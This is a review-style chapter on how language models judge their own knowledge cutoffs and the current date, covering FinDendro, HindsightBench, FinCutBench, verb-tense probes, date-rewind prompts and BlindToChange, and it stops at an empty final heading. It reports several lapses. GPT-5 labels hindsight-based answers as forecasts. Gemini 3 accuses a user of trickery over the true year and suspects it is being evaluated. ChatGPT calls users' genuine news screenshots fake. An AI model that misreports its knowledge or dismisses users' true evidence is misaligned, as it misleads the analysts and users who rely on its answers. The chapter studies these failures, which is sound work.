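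Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using a benchmark they named FinDendro. They focused on backtesting, in which an analyst judges a forecasting method by having it "predict" past periods. To guard against models that already know the outcomes, analysts often rely on the model's stated cutoff, its own account of what it knows, or an instruction to answer as if the date were earlier. FinDendro tests all three safeguards.

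The benchmark contains 2,226 dated US facts from January 1999 to September 2026. They comprise 1,353 monthly economic figures such as inflation and mortgage rates, 540 month-end share prices of large companies, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The correct answer is always the figure first published, not a later revision. Each fact gives rise to four prompts. For US inflation in June 2023 they are:

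- a value question, which asks for the figure and offers 3.0, 3.4, 3.2 and 2.8 percent
- a recall question, which offers each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess by someone who doesn't
- a prediction question, which asks the model to predict the figure and offers each value either as an outcome it already knows or as a forecast of an unknown one
- a dated prediction, which adds an instruction to assume that today is 31 May 2023 and to answer as on that date

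A model could do well on the value questions without remembering anything about the month in question. Inflation and interest rates move slowly, and for 47 percent of the numerical facts, choosing the value closest to the previous month's gives the right answer. Qian and colleagues left these facts out when they measured knowledge, which reduced the numerical facts to 1,007. The Federal Reserve leaves its rate unchanged in 78 percent of months, so for these questions they averaged the accuracy on rises, cuts and unchanged months, giving each equal weight. A model that always answers "unchanged" then scores one third. Random guessing on the resulting 1,340 controlled facts would score

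(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27

The table gives the results in percent. The second column roughly corrects for lucky guesses. If a model knows a share *k* of the facts and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is *k* + 0.27(1 − *k*), so we can recover *k* by subtracting 0.27 from the accuracy and dividing by 0.73.

| Model | Correct | Known, after correcting for guesses | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it denies knowing |
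| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 67 | 38 | 95 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54 | 37 | 28 | 65 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 32 | 20 | 83 | 34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43 | 22 | 48 | 58 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37 | 14 | 69 | 40 | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 12 | 71 | 38 | 31 |

GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o understate what they know. GPT-5 answers 76 percent of the controlled facts correctly but claims to know only 38 percent, and it correctly answers 61 percent of those it says it doesn't know. Llama 3.3 70B claims to know about twice as much as it does after the correction for guesses, although its raw figures of 43 percent correct and 48 percent claimed make it appear fairly well calibrated. The two small Qwen models claim to know about 70 percent of the facts but do little better than chance.

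Knowing and claiming can be compared only roughly, because Qian and colleagues counted claims over all 2,226 facts but measured accuracy over the 1,340 controlled ones. Both samples also include facts from after the models' training, which a model should say it doesn't know. But GPT-5 under-claims even without those facts. It denied knowing 46 percent of the controlled facts from the period it knows, yet chose the right value for 75 percent of the ones it denied. It denied knowing almost all the facts from after that period, and chose the right value for 33 percent of them.

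A model's claims about what it knows do carry some information. Models tend both to deny knowing recent facts and to get them wrong, so a comparison that mixed facts from different periods would exaggerate how informative the claims are. Qian and colleagues therefore compared facts from the same period. Models were still more accurate on the facts they claimed to know, by 39 points for GPT-4o, 18 for GPT-5 and eight for DeepSeek-V3.2.

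The models understated their knowledge most for share prices. GPT-5 got about 59 percent of them right but claimed to know only 5 percent, while GPT-4o got about a third right and claimed to know almost none. For Federal Reserve decisions, what the models claimed to know was much closer to what they knew. This may be because a model's denial depends partly on the kind of question. An exact closing price from fifteen years ago looks like something nobody would remember, and post-training may well teach a model to deny knowing such a price whether or not it has learned it.

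A model may honestly deny knowing an answer that it can recognise but not recall. GPT-5 said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then picked the correct value, 55.51 dollars, from four options. A person can also recognise a name on a list that she couldn't have recalled unaided, and she could honestly say "I don't know, but I'd guess this one". Multiple-choice questions can't separate recognition from recall. The difference hardly matters for a backtest, since recognising the answer spoils the forecast just as much. It matters more for whether the model misjudges its own knowledge, and a test in which models write out the price would help settle that.

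### Where knowledge ends and where claims end

Qian and colleagues also estimated two dates for each model. The end of knowledge, which is the model's effective cutoff for these facts, depends on its accuracy from 2015 to 2020. If *B* is that accuracy and *C* is chance, the threshold is halfway between them:

T = C + ½(B − C)

A model's knowledge ends in the last quarter for which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above a threshold *T*. For a model with 80 percent accuracy in the earlier period, *T* is 0.27 + ½(0.80 − 0.27), or about 0.54. The model's claims end in the last quarter for which the share of facts it claims to know stays above half the 2015–2020 share.

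| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Self-reported cutoff | Stated cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | July–September 2024 | July–September 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | July–September 2024 | October–December 2024 | July 2024 | None found |
| GPT-4o | January–March 2023 | April–June 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | April–June 2021 | January–March 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

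GPT-5's knowledge and claims both end in the quarter of its stated cutoff, so it stops claiming at the right time even though it claims too little before then. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy falls to chance after mid-2021, its claims continue for another seven quarters, and both the model and Meta give a cutoff of December 2023. If someone asks it for a mortgage rate from 2022, it may well claim to know the figure and be no more accurate than a guess. (*Simulated Ignorance Fails*, unlike Qian and colleagues, gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a stated cutoff, January 2025.)

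The date for Llama can't be the end of all its knowledge. On Pęzik and colleagues' event questions, the same model did well for events up to February 2023 and had some knowledge of events up to September. News events such as a celebrity's death generate many articles that agree on the answer, while an exchange rate for one month may appear in only a few tables. So the model's knowledge of monthly figures probably ends long before its knowledge of the news.

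Sampling also makes the boundaries imprecise. FinDendro has about 30 controlled facts per quarter after 2020, so each two-quarter average rests on about 60. With one answer per prompt, chance alone typically moves the average by six or seven percentage points. That error is small relative to the drop in GPT-5's accuracy, but larger relative to the drop in a weak model's. Lowering the thresholds from a half to a third moved GPT-5's and DeepSeek-V3.2's boundaries by at most one calendar quarter. Llama's claims of knowledge still extended six or seven quarters beyond its actual knowledge, but GPT-4o's gap grew from one quarter to six.

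To check the method against known cutoffs, the researchers tried eleven small models whose developers had excluded training text from after a chosen date between 2014 and 2022, but all of them scored near chance both before and after their cutoffs.

### What happens when the prompt gives a past date

In the dated predictions, telling a model to assume an earlier date changed how often it claimed to know the outcome already, but barely changed its accuracy. Without a date, GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome in 39 percent of the questions. With the earlier date, this fell to 1 percent, while its accuracy went from 76 to 75 percent. Llama's claims fell from 63 percent to none, and its accuracy stayed at 41 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed knowledge more often with the earlier date, 46 percent of the time instead of 37, with no real change in accuracy.

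The prompt told GPT-5 to answer as it would have on the earlier date, when nobody knew the outcome, so it would be unfair to call its denials of knowing the outcome false. But although it claimed to be predicting, its answers still drew on later information. For periods covered by its training data, it labelled 99 percent of its answers as predictions, and about 82 percent of those were correct. For later periods, its accuracy was 39 percent. An analyst who trusted the labels would wrongly conclude that GPT-5 was remarkably good at forecasting events up to the autumn of 2024.

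Jia (2026) found in *HindsightBench* that a date in the prompt can also bring out what a model remembers. Jia gave models a snapshot of US economic data for one month and asked for trading ideas, each predicting rising or falling prices. Some prompts included the snapshot's date and others omitted it. Jia measured how much more often a model predicted falls in crisis months, such as October 2008, than in calm ones. Showing the date widened this difference by 38 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5. When Jia gave the data a false date, five and a half years from the real one, the models' pessimism tended to match the false date instead of the data. All six models from 2026 reacted to dates in this way.

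### Do other measurements agree?

Jia also measured where models' knowledge ends. For each month, Jia gave the model only the date and asked, usually 20 times, which way the outcome had gone. The candidate cutoff was the last month in which the model's tendency to recall an outcome stayed above 0.1. Jia accepted it only if the recalled directions were right more often than chance. Twelve of 15 models passed, and their cutoffs ranged from December 2023 to October 2025.

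Seven of the twelve models have a stated cutoff. In five of these, knowledge ended earlier than stated, by three months for Claude Sonnet 5 and up to eight for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4-mini's knowledge ended one month later than stated, which is within the method's margin of error, and Llama 3.1 70B's ended in December 2023, as Meta stated.

This supports Qian and colleagues' general point that knowledge often ends before the stated date, but the two benchmarks have no model in common, and HindsightBench doesn't measure whether models claim to know something. The results disagree on the closest comparison, between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. These models have the same stated cutoff, and their accuracy on the event questions dropped within a week of each other, yet Jia puts the end of 3.1's knowledge ten quarters later than Qian and colleagues put the end of 3.3's. The most likely reason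 is that remembering whether a market rose or fell takes much less knowledge than picking the right interest rate from four close values.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) made a third measurement, on newer models, in *FinCutBench*. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, half about China and half about the United States, and asked each question three times. They then fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a curve that starts at a high level, declines in a straight line and levels off at a low level. They took the first month at the low level as the boundary.

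By this measure, some models' knowledge extends past their stated cutoffs. The boundary for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is June 2026, about two months after Astra's stated cutoff and four months after Sol's. Paleka and colleagues had expected overruns of about that length. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 reach the low level in the month of their stated cutoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 also does, in February 2025, although Jia's estimate for that model is October 2024. This conflict isn't serious, because the boundary for Haiku 4.5 ranged from July 2024 to April 2025 when Li and colleagues resampled their questions.

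Benchmarks disagree partly because they define the end of a model's knowledge differently. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy starts to fall in October 2025 and reaches its lowest point in June 2026. A rule like FinDendro's, which looks for the halfway point of the decline, would put the end at about February 2026. A model asked for its cutoff could reasonably give any of these three dates, and a user given only a month wouldn't know which point the model meant.

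### Dating one's own reports

A scientist who returns from six months at an Antarctic station can tell which of her statements about home need a date, because she knows when her evidence stopped and roughly what might have changed since. If someone asks her who runs the city museum, she can say who ran it in March, when she left. She doesn't need to add a date when she says where the museum is.

A model that can't tell when its evidence ends can't date its claims accurately, and adding a date by rule won't fix the problem. Suppose GPT-OSS-120B began every statement about current affairs with its self-reported cutoff, September 2021. Its knowledge of events runs into 2023, so it could easily state that as of September 2021 the British prime minister was Rishi Sunak, who took office in October 2022. The original sentence was true when someone wrote it, but the added date makes it false. Llama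 3.3 70B would tend to make the opposite error. If it gave a mortgage rate from 2021 and added "as of December 2023", it would present the rate as current after two and a half years for which it had almost no such evidence.

The results for GPT-5 look more encouraging, since it disclaimed nearly everything from after its knowledge ended. But every FinDendro question names a month, so a model that has learned its cutoff from its developer only has to compare two dates. To see that its answer to an undated question such as "Who is the mayor of Paris?" might be out of date, the model would need to know roughly when its information about mayors stopped and what the date is now.

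A developer can put both dates in the system prompt, which would at least replace a borrowed September 2021 with a sensible date. But a single cutoff for the whole model will still be wrong for some subjects. Even within finance, Li and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 5.5's knowledge of market movements ended in March 2026, of industries in June, and of economic policy in August.

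## Can a model tell what year it is when it is asked?

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince the model that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had pretraining data only through 2024 and no internet connection at first. Karpathy wrote on X that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it" (quoted by van Adrichem and colleagues). According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model changed its answer after a single Google search, then expressed astonishment and apologised. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) adds that other users replied with similar stories, some about who held political office.

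A language model has no clock, so it can get the date only from the prompt, a search tool, or inference. It is therefore unsurprising that Gemini 3 started with the wrong year, but harder to explain why it kept rejecting the correct one.

### True dates taken for fiction

Other people have had the same problem in ordinary work. On Google's developer forum, a user called raoul described showing a model a picture of a log with a date in 2026. The model treated the date as a bug and tried to fix it, and he couldn't get it to accept the date. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, another thread on the forum, a user shared a security camera image and the model replied that the year was wrong. A second user got the right date from the Gemini web app, but May 2024 from the same model in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. A third explained that the web app gives its models tools to look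 up the date.

Models sometimes reject a year that their training data cover. In 2025, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, asked Google's Nano Banana for the main events of December 2024. As van Adrichem and colleagues note, it replied that this date was in the future, although its stated cutoff was June 2025.

*Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, also examines the reasoning that Gemini 3 displayed before answering. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth. But in its reasoning, it had taken 2026 search results mentioning Vice President JD Vance as signs of satire or an alternate reality. In another conversation, the prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, and the model counted this in its reasoning as further evidence of a test. The author says the model still nearly always reached a reasonable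 answer. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model often assumes it is being evaluated when it isn't, so its doubts about dates may be part of a wider habit.

These are anecdotes about one company's models, and people share such stories because they are funny, so we can't infer from them how often the problem occurs or whether other companies' models have it.

One likely cause is the training corpus. If a corpus closes at the end of 2024, every page in it that describes the events of 2026 is a forecast, a piece of fiction or a mistake. A model that learns to treat such pages as invented will be right about all of them during training, but when people use it in 2026, the same habit will make it treat real news as invented. Pretraining can't correct this, because the corpus contains no reports of events that happened after it closed.

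### The year that a model's verbs imply

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested whether models have a consistent idea of the current year, and they measured it in two ways. The first doesn't ask for the year at all. They gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and looked at which verb it expected next. If it expects "was", it is treating 1960 as past. They repeated this for other years and added up the probabilities of the past forms ("was" and "were") and of the present and future forms ("is", "are" and "will"). The associative current year is the first year for which the second total is larger:

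associative current year = the first *y* for which P_past(*y*) < P_present/future(*y*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives the past forms a probability of 0.60 and the other forms 0.33 after "In 2021 there", but gives the past forms 0.42 and the others 0.51 after "In 2022 there". Its associative current year is then 2022. Adding a month to the prompt gives a finer estimate.

They applied this to 13 base models. The table gives some of the results alongside the estimates from perplexity.

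| Model | End of training data | Lowest perplexity on Wikipedia | Year from verb tense | Month from verb tense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2020 | May 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 | January 2023 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 | January 2024 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 | January 2029 |
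| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 | April 2023 |

The estimates of the year from verb tense were off from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, and the estimates of the month were off by 0.75 years. OLMo 2 7B, whose answer was five years too late, accounts for more than half of the 0.75-year average. Without it, that average falls to under five months. The perplexity estimates were off by 2.71 years on average.

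The verb-tense method is clearly better at finding when a corpus closed. The perplexity method from *Dated Data* is meant to find which version of a source a model matches best, so doing worse at this task doesn't make it a failure.

Suppose a corpus contains nine copies of a page from 2019 and one from 2023. The model will probably have its lowest perplexity on the 2019 wording. But only the 2023 page can describe a flood or an election in 2022 in the past tense, so it has much more influence on the tense the model expects after "In 2022 there". Verb tense can't show which version of the tax code the model learned, though, and someone who wants tax advice needs to know that.

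Old pages still influence the tense somewhat, because a page from 2019 that mentions 2022 uses the future tense. The last year of a corpus is also thinly covered, so few pages describe it in the past tense. Both effects should make the estimate too early, and it was too early for eight of the 13 models and too late for one.

Counts from the corpus support this account. OLMo 2's developers trained it in two stages, first on a large general collection and then on a smaller selected one. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each tense followed the exact words "In [year] there" in samples from both collections. Their definition, applied to these counts, gives 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. The 1-billion-weight model moved from 2021 to 2023, and the 7-billion-weight model from 2022 to 2024. So the verb tenses a model predicts seem to follow those in its training text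 fairly closely.

It is less clear that this amounts to an idea of the present. In another test, the researchers replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those games took place in 2026, after the models' training data ended, but all four versions of OLMo 2 tested still favoured the past tense. This may be partly because English sentences that begin this way usually tell a story. But if a model could work out roughly what year it was and when each event was due, we would expect future events to produce more future-tense verbs, and they didn't.

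### The year that a model states

For the second, more direct measure, Van Adrichem and colleagues asked models for the current year with ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is" for base models and "As of today, what is the year?" for models with post-training. The average answer, rounded to a whole year, is the declarative current year.

Before post-training, OLMo 2's answers were scattered. At the end of pretraining, the 1-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts, and the larger model's averaged 2016. Neither average matches 2023, when the training data ends, or 2008 and 2010, the years most common in the pretraining text. After the first step of post-training, which used example dialogues, both models answered 2023 to every prompt. The smaller model's probability for its answer rose from about 6 percent to 60 percent.

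To find out what had changed, the researchers repeated this training on altered dialogues. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76 percent of the data, the model consistently answered 2021. When they instead added a constant to every year, the answers shifted accordingly, and a model trained on dialogues shifted by 200 years answered 2223. Training a model to follow instructions apparently makes its answers more consistent, and the years in the examples largely determine which year it gives.

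The year a model states is therefore also testimony, because it comes from the dialogues the developer used. It was roughly right when people compiled them. Van Adrichem and colleagues accurately describe OLMo 2's answer, 2023, as aligned with its training cutoff, but a user who asked in 2026 would get an answer three years out of date.

### Changing one year and not the other

The simplest way to correct the stated year is to put the date in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with every year from 1900 to 2250 on a copy of OLMo 2 1B whose post-training had included a system prompt with the year in it. The model stated the supplied year in 94.6 percent of cases, but its verb tense matched that year in only 1.7 percent. A copy without this training stated the supplied year about half the time.

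They also tried the shifted dialogues, and methods that edit selected weights. The table shows some results for the same small model. In each cell, the first number is the year the model stated and the second is the year its verb tense implied.

| Target year | Year in the system prompt | Dialogues with shifted years | Weights edited to change verb tense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | 1988, 2022 | 1988, 2020 | 2023, 1988 |
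| 2017 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2020 | 2022, 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029, 2029 | 2030, 2029 | 2023, 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058, 2030 | 2058, 2050 | 2023, 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223, 2023 | 2223, 2022 | 2022, 2223 |

No method reliably changed both the stated year and the year implied by verb tense. Editing the weights to change verb tense brought the implied year within six years of every target, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Editing them to change the stated year did so without moving the implied year.

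The two answers also seem to come from different internal processes. In OLMo 2 7B, the researchers found that a single direction in the activations at the last token of the year controls tense. When they copied the value along that direction from a prompt with a different year, the model's verb changed to match the new year. They found no such place for the stated year, and the tokens and layers that mattered depended on the wording of the question.

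The 1.7 percent success rate probably understates how well prompting can work. Success required an exact match, and most of the target years were decades or centuries away from the training data. A model with no training data about 2058 has little basis for continuing "In 2058 there" with "was", regardless of the prompt. Users usually need to bridge a gap of only one to three years. For the target of 2029, six years after the training data ended, the verb tense did follow the prompt. One case is weak evidence, but it falls within the period when these models would be in use.

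Larger models were not consistently better. Three Qwen 3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion weights, stated the supplied year every time, but their verb tense matched it in 0.6, 1.1 and 53.3 percent of cases. Gemma 3 27B stated the right year in only 29.6 percent of cases, compared with 98.6 percent for a version less than half its size. All these models are much smaller than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, and only the developers of those two can edit their weights to repeat the full experiment.

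A model can give the correct date when asked and still write as if it were some other year. For example, it might state the date correctly and then write a summary of a technology that doesn't treat last year as past.

### Asking a model to go back in time

Researchers who test forecasting have tried the reverse, which is to tell a model that the date is earlier than it really is. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, used a prompt to set an earlier knowledge cutoff and checked whether the answers changed to suit it. They wrote three kinds of question:

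- 675 questions about facts, such as who is president of the United States, with the cutoff set to 2022
- 303 questions about words, such as what "TikTok" means, with the cutoff set to around 2010, before the video app existed
- 689 questions about consequences, such as when the Tokyo Olympics will take place, with the cutoff set to 2018

The right answer to the last example is 2020, the year the organisers had planned for, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the games until 2021.

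Across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the prompt worked for about 82.5 percent of the questions about facts, 70 percent of those about words and 19.2 percent of those about consequences. The figure for words is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers counted even a slight movement towards the older meaning as a success, and a random change of wording would move an answer in that direction about half the time.

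Models that write out their reasoning before they answer did much better on consequences. The table gives the success rate in percent, averaged over the two prompts Gao and colleagues tried.

| Model | Facts | Words | Consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84 | 67 | 71 |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89 | 59 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79 | 57 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 86 | 72 | 17 |

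This makes sense if the difficulty is recognizing which facts depend on others. A question about "the president in 2022" names the period, so the model only has to retrieve the matching fact. But a question about the Olympics doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to infer that the date it retrieves depends on an event it is supposed to ignore. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that prompts built around recall beat both direct answers and ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and help most with questions like the Olympics one.

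Qian and colleagues found that accuracy barely changed when the model assumed an earlier date. Their finding is consistent with these results because their questions were about a named month, for which the correct figure was the same whatever date the model assumed, whereas the correct answer to the question about the president changed between 2022 and 2025.

Moving the date in a prompt forward does less for a user who wants current information than moving it back. If the prompt correctly gives the date as 2028 but the model's training data ended in 2026, the model has no 2028 answer to choose. It can only use the date to work out how old its latest answer is.

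### Working out the date without a clock

A model with no date in its prompt can still make a sensible estimate of the current date. It is released some months after its training data end, and users then ask it questions for a year or more. The last month covered by those data is therefore one of the least likely dates for a question.

Suppose that release comes *g* months after the cutoff and that people use the model evenly over the following *L* months. The elapsed time between the cutoff and a question is then equally likely to be anything from *g* to *g* + *L*, and on average it is

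E = g + L/2

If a model is released six months after its corpus ends and is used for eighteen months, the expected time since the cutoff is 6 + 9 = 15 months. For a model whose corpus ends with June 2026, questions would arrive between January 2027 and June 2028. Twelve of those eighteen months fall in 2027 and six in 2028, so the model should give 2027 a probability of two thirds, 2028 one third, and 2026 zero. If it has to name one date, the best guess is the end of September 2027.

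The answer depends on the assumptions, though not so much that the cutoff becomes a good guess:

| Months from cutoff to release | Use after release | Expected elapsed time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Even over 18 months | 15 months |
| 2 | Even over 18 months | 11 months |
| 6 | Falling steadily to zero over 18 months | 12 months |
| 2 | Even over 36 months | 20 months |

Six months is longer than the recent gaps between cutoff and release, which ran from about two to five months for the models compared at the start. Eighteen months may be too short for some models. Anthropic has listed Claude Opus 3, with training data up to August 2023, on the same help page as Claude Opus 4.7, whose data run to January 2026. Anyone who used Claude Opus 3 while both were listed did so at least 29 months after its cutoff. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* describes Claude Opus 4.7 as a model "from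 an earlier generation" that remains available to people who prefer it.

Models tend to report a training cutoff that is too early, and an estimate of the current year that starts from that cutoff will be too early by the same amount. A better starting point is the latest event the model has any record of.

This reasoning would have helped Gemini 3 in its argument with Karpathy. With data through 2024, and again assuming release six months after the cutoff and eighteen months of use, it should have assigned a probability of zero to 2024, one third to 2025 and two thirds to 2026. It would then have found a user's claim that it was 2025 plausible and accepted it without proof.

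A model that starts out nearly certain that the year is 2024 would be reasonable to doubt evidence that it is 2025, and to look for reasons why the user might be lying. Suppose that the model gives odds of a million to one against 2025, and that a user shows it a news article which is a thousand times more likely to exist if the date is real than if the user is playing a trick. By Bayes' rule, the odds against 2025 are still a thousand to one. A second article of the same strength would make the odds even, but only if it were independent of the first, and a user who forged one article could easily forge two. Whether or not Gemini 3 did anything like this calculation, the fault would lie in the starting odds, which more evidence corrects only slowly.

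A language model can always expect a long gap between the end of its training data and the time it is used, because that data contains plenty of text about how developers build and release language models. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggested telling models this in training, by explaining that search results will one day surprise them as they would surprise someone who had spent months in a cave.

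### What developers tell their models about the date

A developer can avoid much of this guesswork by supplying the date. Anthropic does this in its system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026 and published in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The prompt gives the reliable knowledge cutoff as the end of June 2026 and has a slot where software fills in the current date and time. It tells the model to answer as a highly informed person from June 2026 would if they were talking to someone from that later date.

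With both dates in front of it, the model can find the elapsed time by subtraction. The prompt also covers several cases in which the gap matters:

- If a user asks about current news or officeholders, Claude should give its latest information from before the cutoff, note that it may be outdated, and point to web search.
- If a user mentions something that happened after June 2026, Claude should neither confirm nor deny it unless it can check by searching.
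- If earlier messages in a conversation give a different cutoff, they may be accurate, because users can switch models partway through.

The second instruction would prevent an argument like the one Karpathy had, since a model that follows it has no reason to accuse anyone of a trick. It also stops the model from accepting every false claim about recent events. But it makes the model treat likely and unlikely claims alike. A user who says that a city elected a new mayor on the scheduled day deserves more credence than one who says that the city has moved to another country, and a well-informed visitor from June 2026 would see the difference.

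Anthropic's prompt for Claude 4.6 still stated that Donald Trump was president, as an earlier model's prompt had. According to Willison, the model would otherwise have denied this because of its cutoff combined with what it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the statement from the prompt for Claude 4.7, which Willison attributes to the newer model's reliable cutoff of January 2026. Yet the training data for Claude Opus 4.6 ran to August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. Either Anthropic kept a sentence that the model no longer needed, or seven months of coverage hadn't been enough to make the answer dependable.

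A later prompt, for Claude Opus 5, includes a notice, quoted by Willison, about export controls and a suspension, which happened after the model's training data ended. The notice says that it is the model's only source on these events, that there may have been later developments, and that the model should look for newer information when it can search.

These instructions reach only some users. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. The updates don't apply to the API, through which other companies build Claude into their own products. An earlier version of that page gives the current date as an example of information Anthropic supplies in its apps, so a company that uses the API has to add the date itself. The same division between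 consumer apps and developer tools probably explains why Gemini gave one user the right date on the web and May 2024 in AI Studio. On Google's forum, raoul was advised to work around the problem by beginning his prompt with a sentence giving today's date.

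## Does access to search solve the problem?

A search tool gives a language model access to testimony newer than its training corpus. The model writes a query, software runs it and adds the results to the prompt, and the model then searches again or answers. Gemini 3 accepted that the year was 2025 after a single search. But most chatbots search only when the model, or a separate program that sorts incoming questions, decides that a question calls for it. A model with a plausible answer from training may give that answer without searching.

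The first benchmarks of up-to-date knowledge barely tested this judgement. As Phukan and colleagues describe them, RealTime QA takes new questions from news quizzes every week, while FreshQA has a fixed set of 600 questions, and its maintainers recheck the answers weekly. In both, the question specifies what to look up.

### Chatbots that denied Maduro's capture

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. When the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about it hours later, the reply began "That didn't happen," according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an article by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. The Spanish newspaper Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) reports that ChatGPT kept denying the attack for most of the day and told users that the news screenshots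 they uploaded were fake.

Wired called such errors expected behaviour, because the training data of the version it used ended in September 2024. The Tow Center disagreed. It asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. That is probably right, although one repeated question can't rule out a change in OpenAI's search settings or an effect of two more days of news coverage. The old training data still mattered, because it was the source of the claim that Maduro was in office, which a search would have corrected.

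Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, also denied the capture. A spokesman told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore spent less computation on the answer. CJR calls the reply technically accurate because Perplexity wrote that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". This seems too generous, because the date applies only to the claim that he was president, and Perplexity also wrote, with no date, that there had been no such invasion.

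### Requests that don't mention the change

Someone who asks about Maduro's capture at least signals that something may have happened. Phukan and colleagues designed BlindToChange to test models on requests that give no such signal. They used Wikidata to collect 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office that occurred between February and June 2026, including Hidalgo's. Four of the eight models they tested had no stated cutoff, and the latest cutoff among the other four was January 2026.

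One example is Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist who died on 5 March 2026. The direct question is whether he is alive. In the indirect request, someone compiling an anthology on the history of programming languages wants a new foreword by a veteran British computer scientist known for criticising early design flaws. Hoare is an obvious candidate because he introduced the null reference, a common cause of program crashes, and later called it his "billion-dollar mistake".

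A model that answers from memory and suggests inviting Hoare fails the test. A model could also fail after searching, because a search for British critics of early programming languages will probably return articles from when Hoare was alive, which wouldn't suggest that he can't write a foreword. To be reasonably sure of finding out that he has died, the model has to search for whether he is still alive. Its answer passes if it leaves him out or mentions him only in ways consistent with his death.

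Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote five indirect requests for each event. All the requests about deaths call for the person to take part in something in the future, while the requests about offices require authority that only the current holder has. The researchers put each request to each model three times with search turned off, and kept it for a given model only if all three of that model's answers recommended the outdated person. Of the 10,390 requests about deaths, this left 935 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 3,092 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

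Because of this filter, every model would score zero on its own requests without search. If a model leaves the person out when search is on, search is the most likely reason. Some omissions will still be due to chance, since a model that recommends someone nine times out of ten has a 73 percent chance of passing the filter.

Another language model judged the answers. One of the researchers labelled 800 of them without seeing the model's judgments, and the two agreed at least 98.5 percent of the time on each kind of question.

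### How often the models missed the change

The researchers tested each model at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that mainly controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at high effort for the six models tested with the provider's own search tool.

| Model | Deaths, direct | Deaths, indirect | Offices, direct | Offices, indirect |
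| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 87.5 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100 | 72.5 | 99.0 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 69.0 | 96.0 | 85.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5 | 64.5 | 91.0 | 74.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0 | 34.5 | 89.6 | 72.2 |

The median drop from direct to indirect accuracy was larger for deaths (27.5 points at high effort and 40.5 at low effort) than for offices (15.0 and 18.7 points). Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check who holds an office more readily because officeholders change routinely.

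These figures don't estimate how often users receive outdated recommendations. The filter kept only requests for which a model reliably suggested the outdated person. For Claude Opus 4.7, this removed 91 percent of the requests about deaths. On the other hand, the scoring checks for only one name, so an answer that recommends another dead computer scientist instead of Hoare still counts as correct. The rows also can't be used to rank the models, because each model was tested on its own selection of requests.

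### Why they missed it

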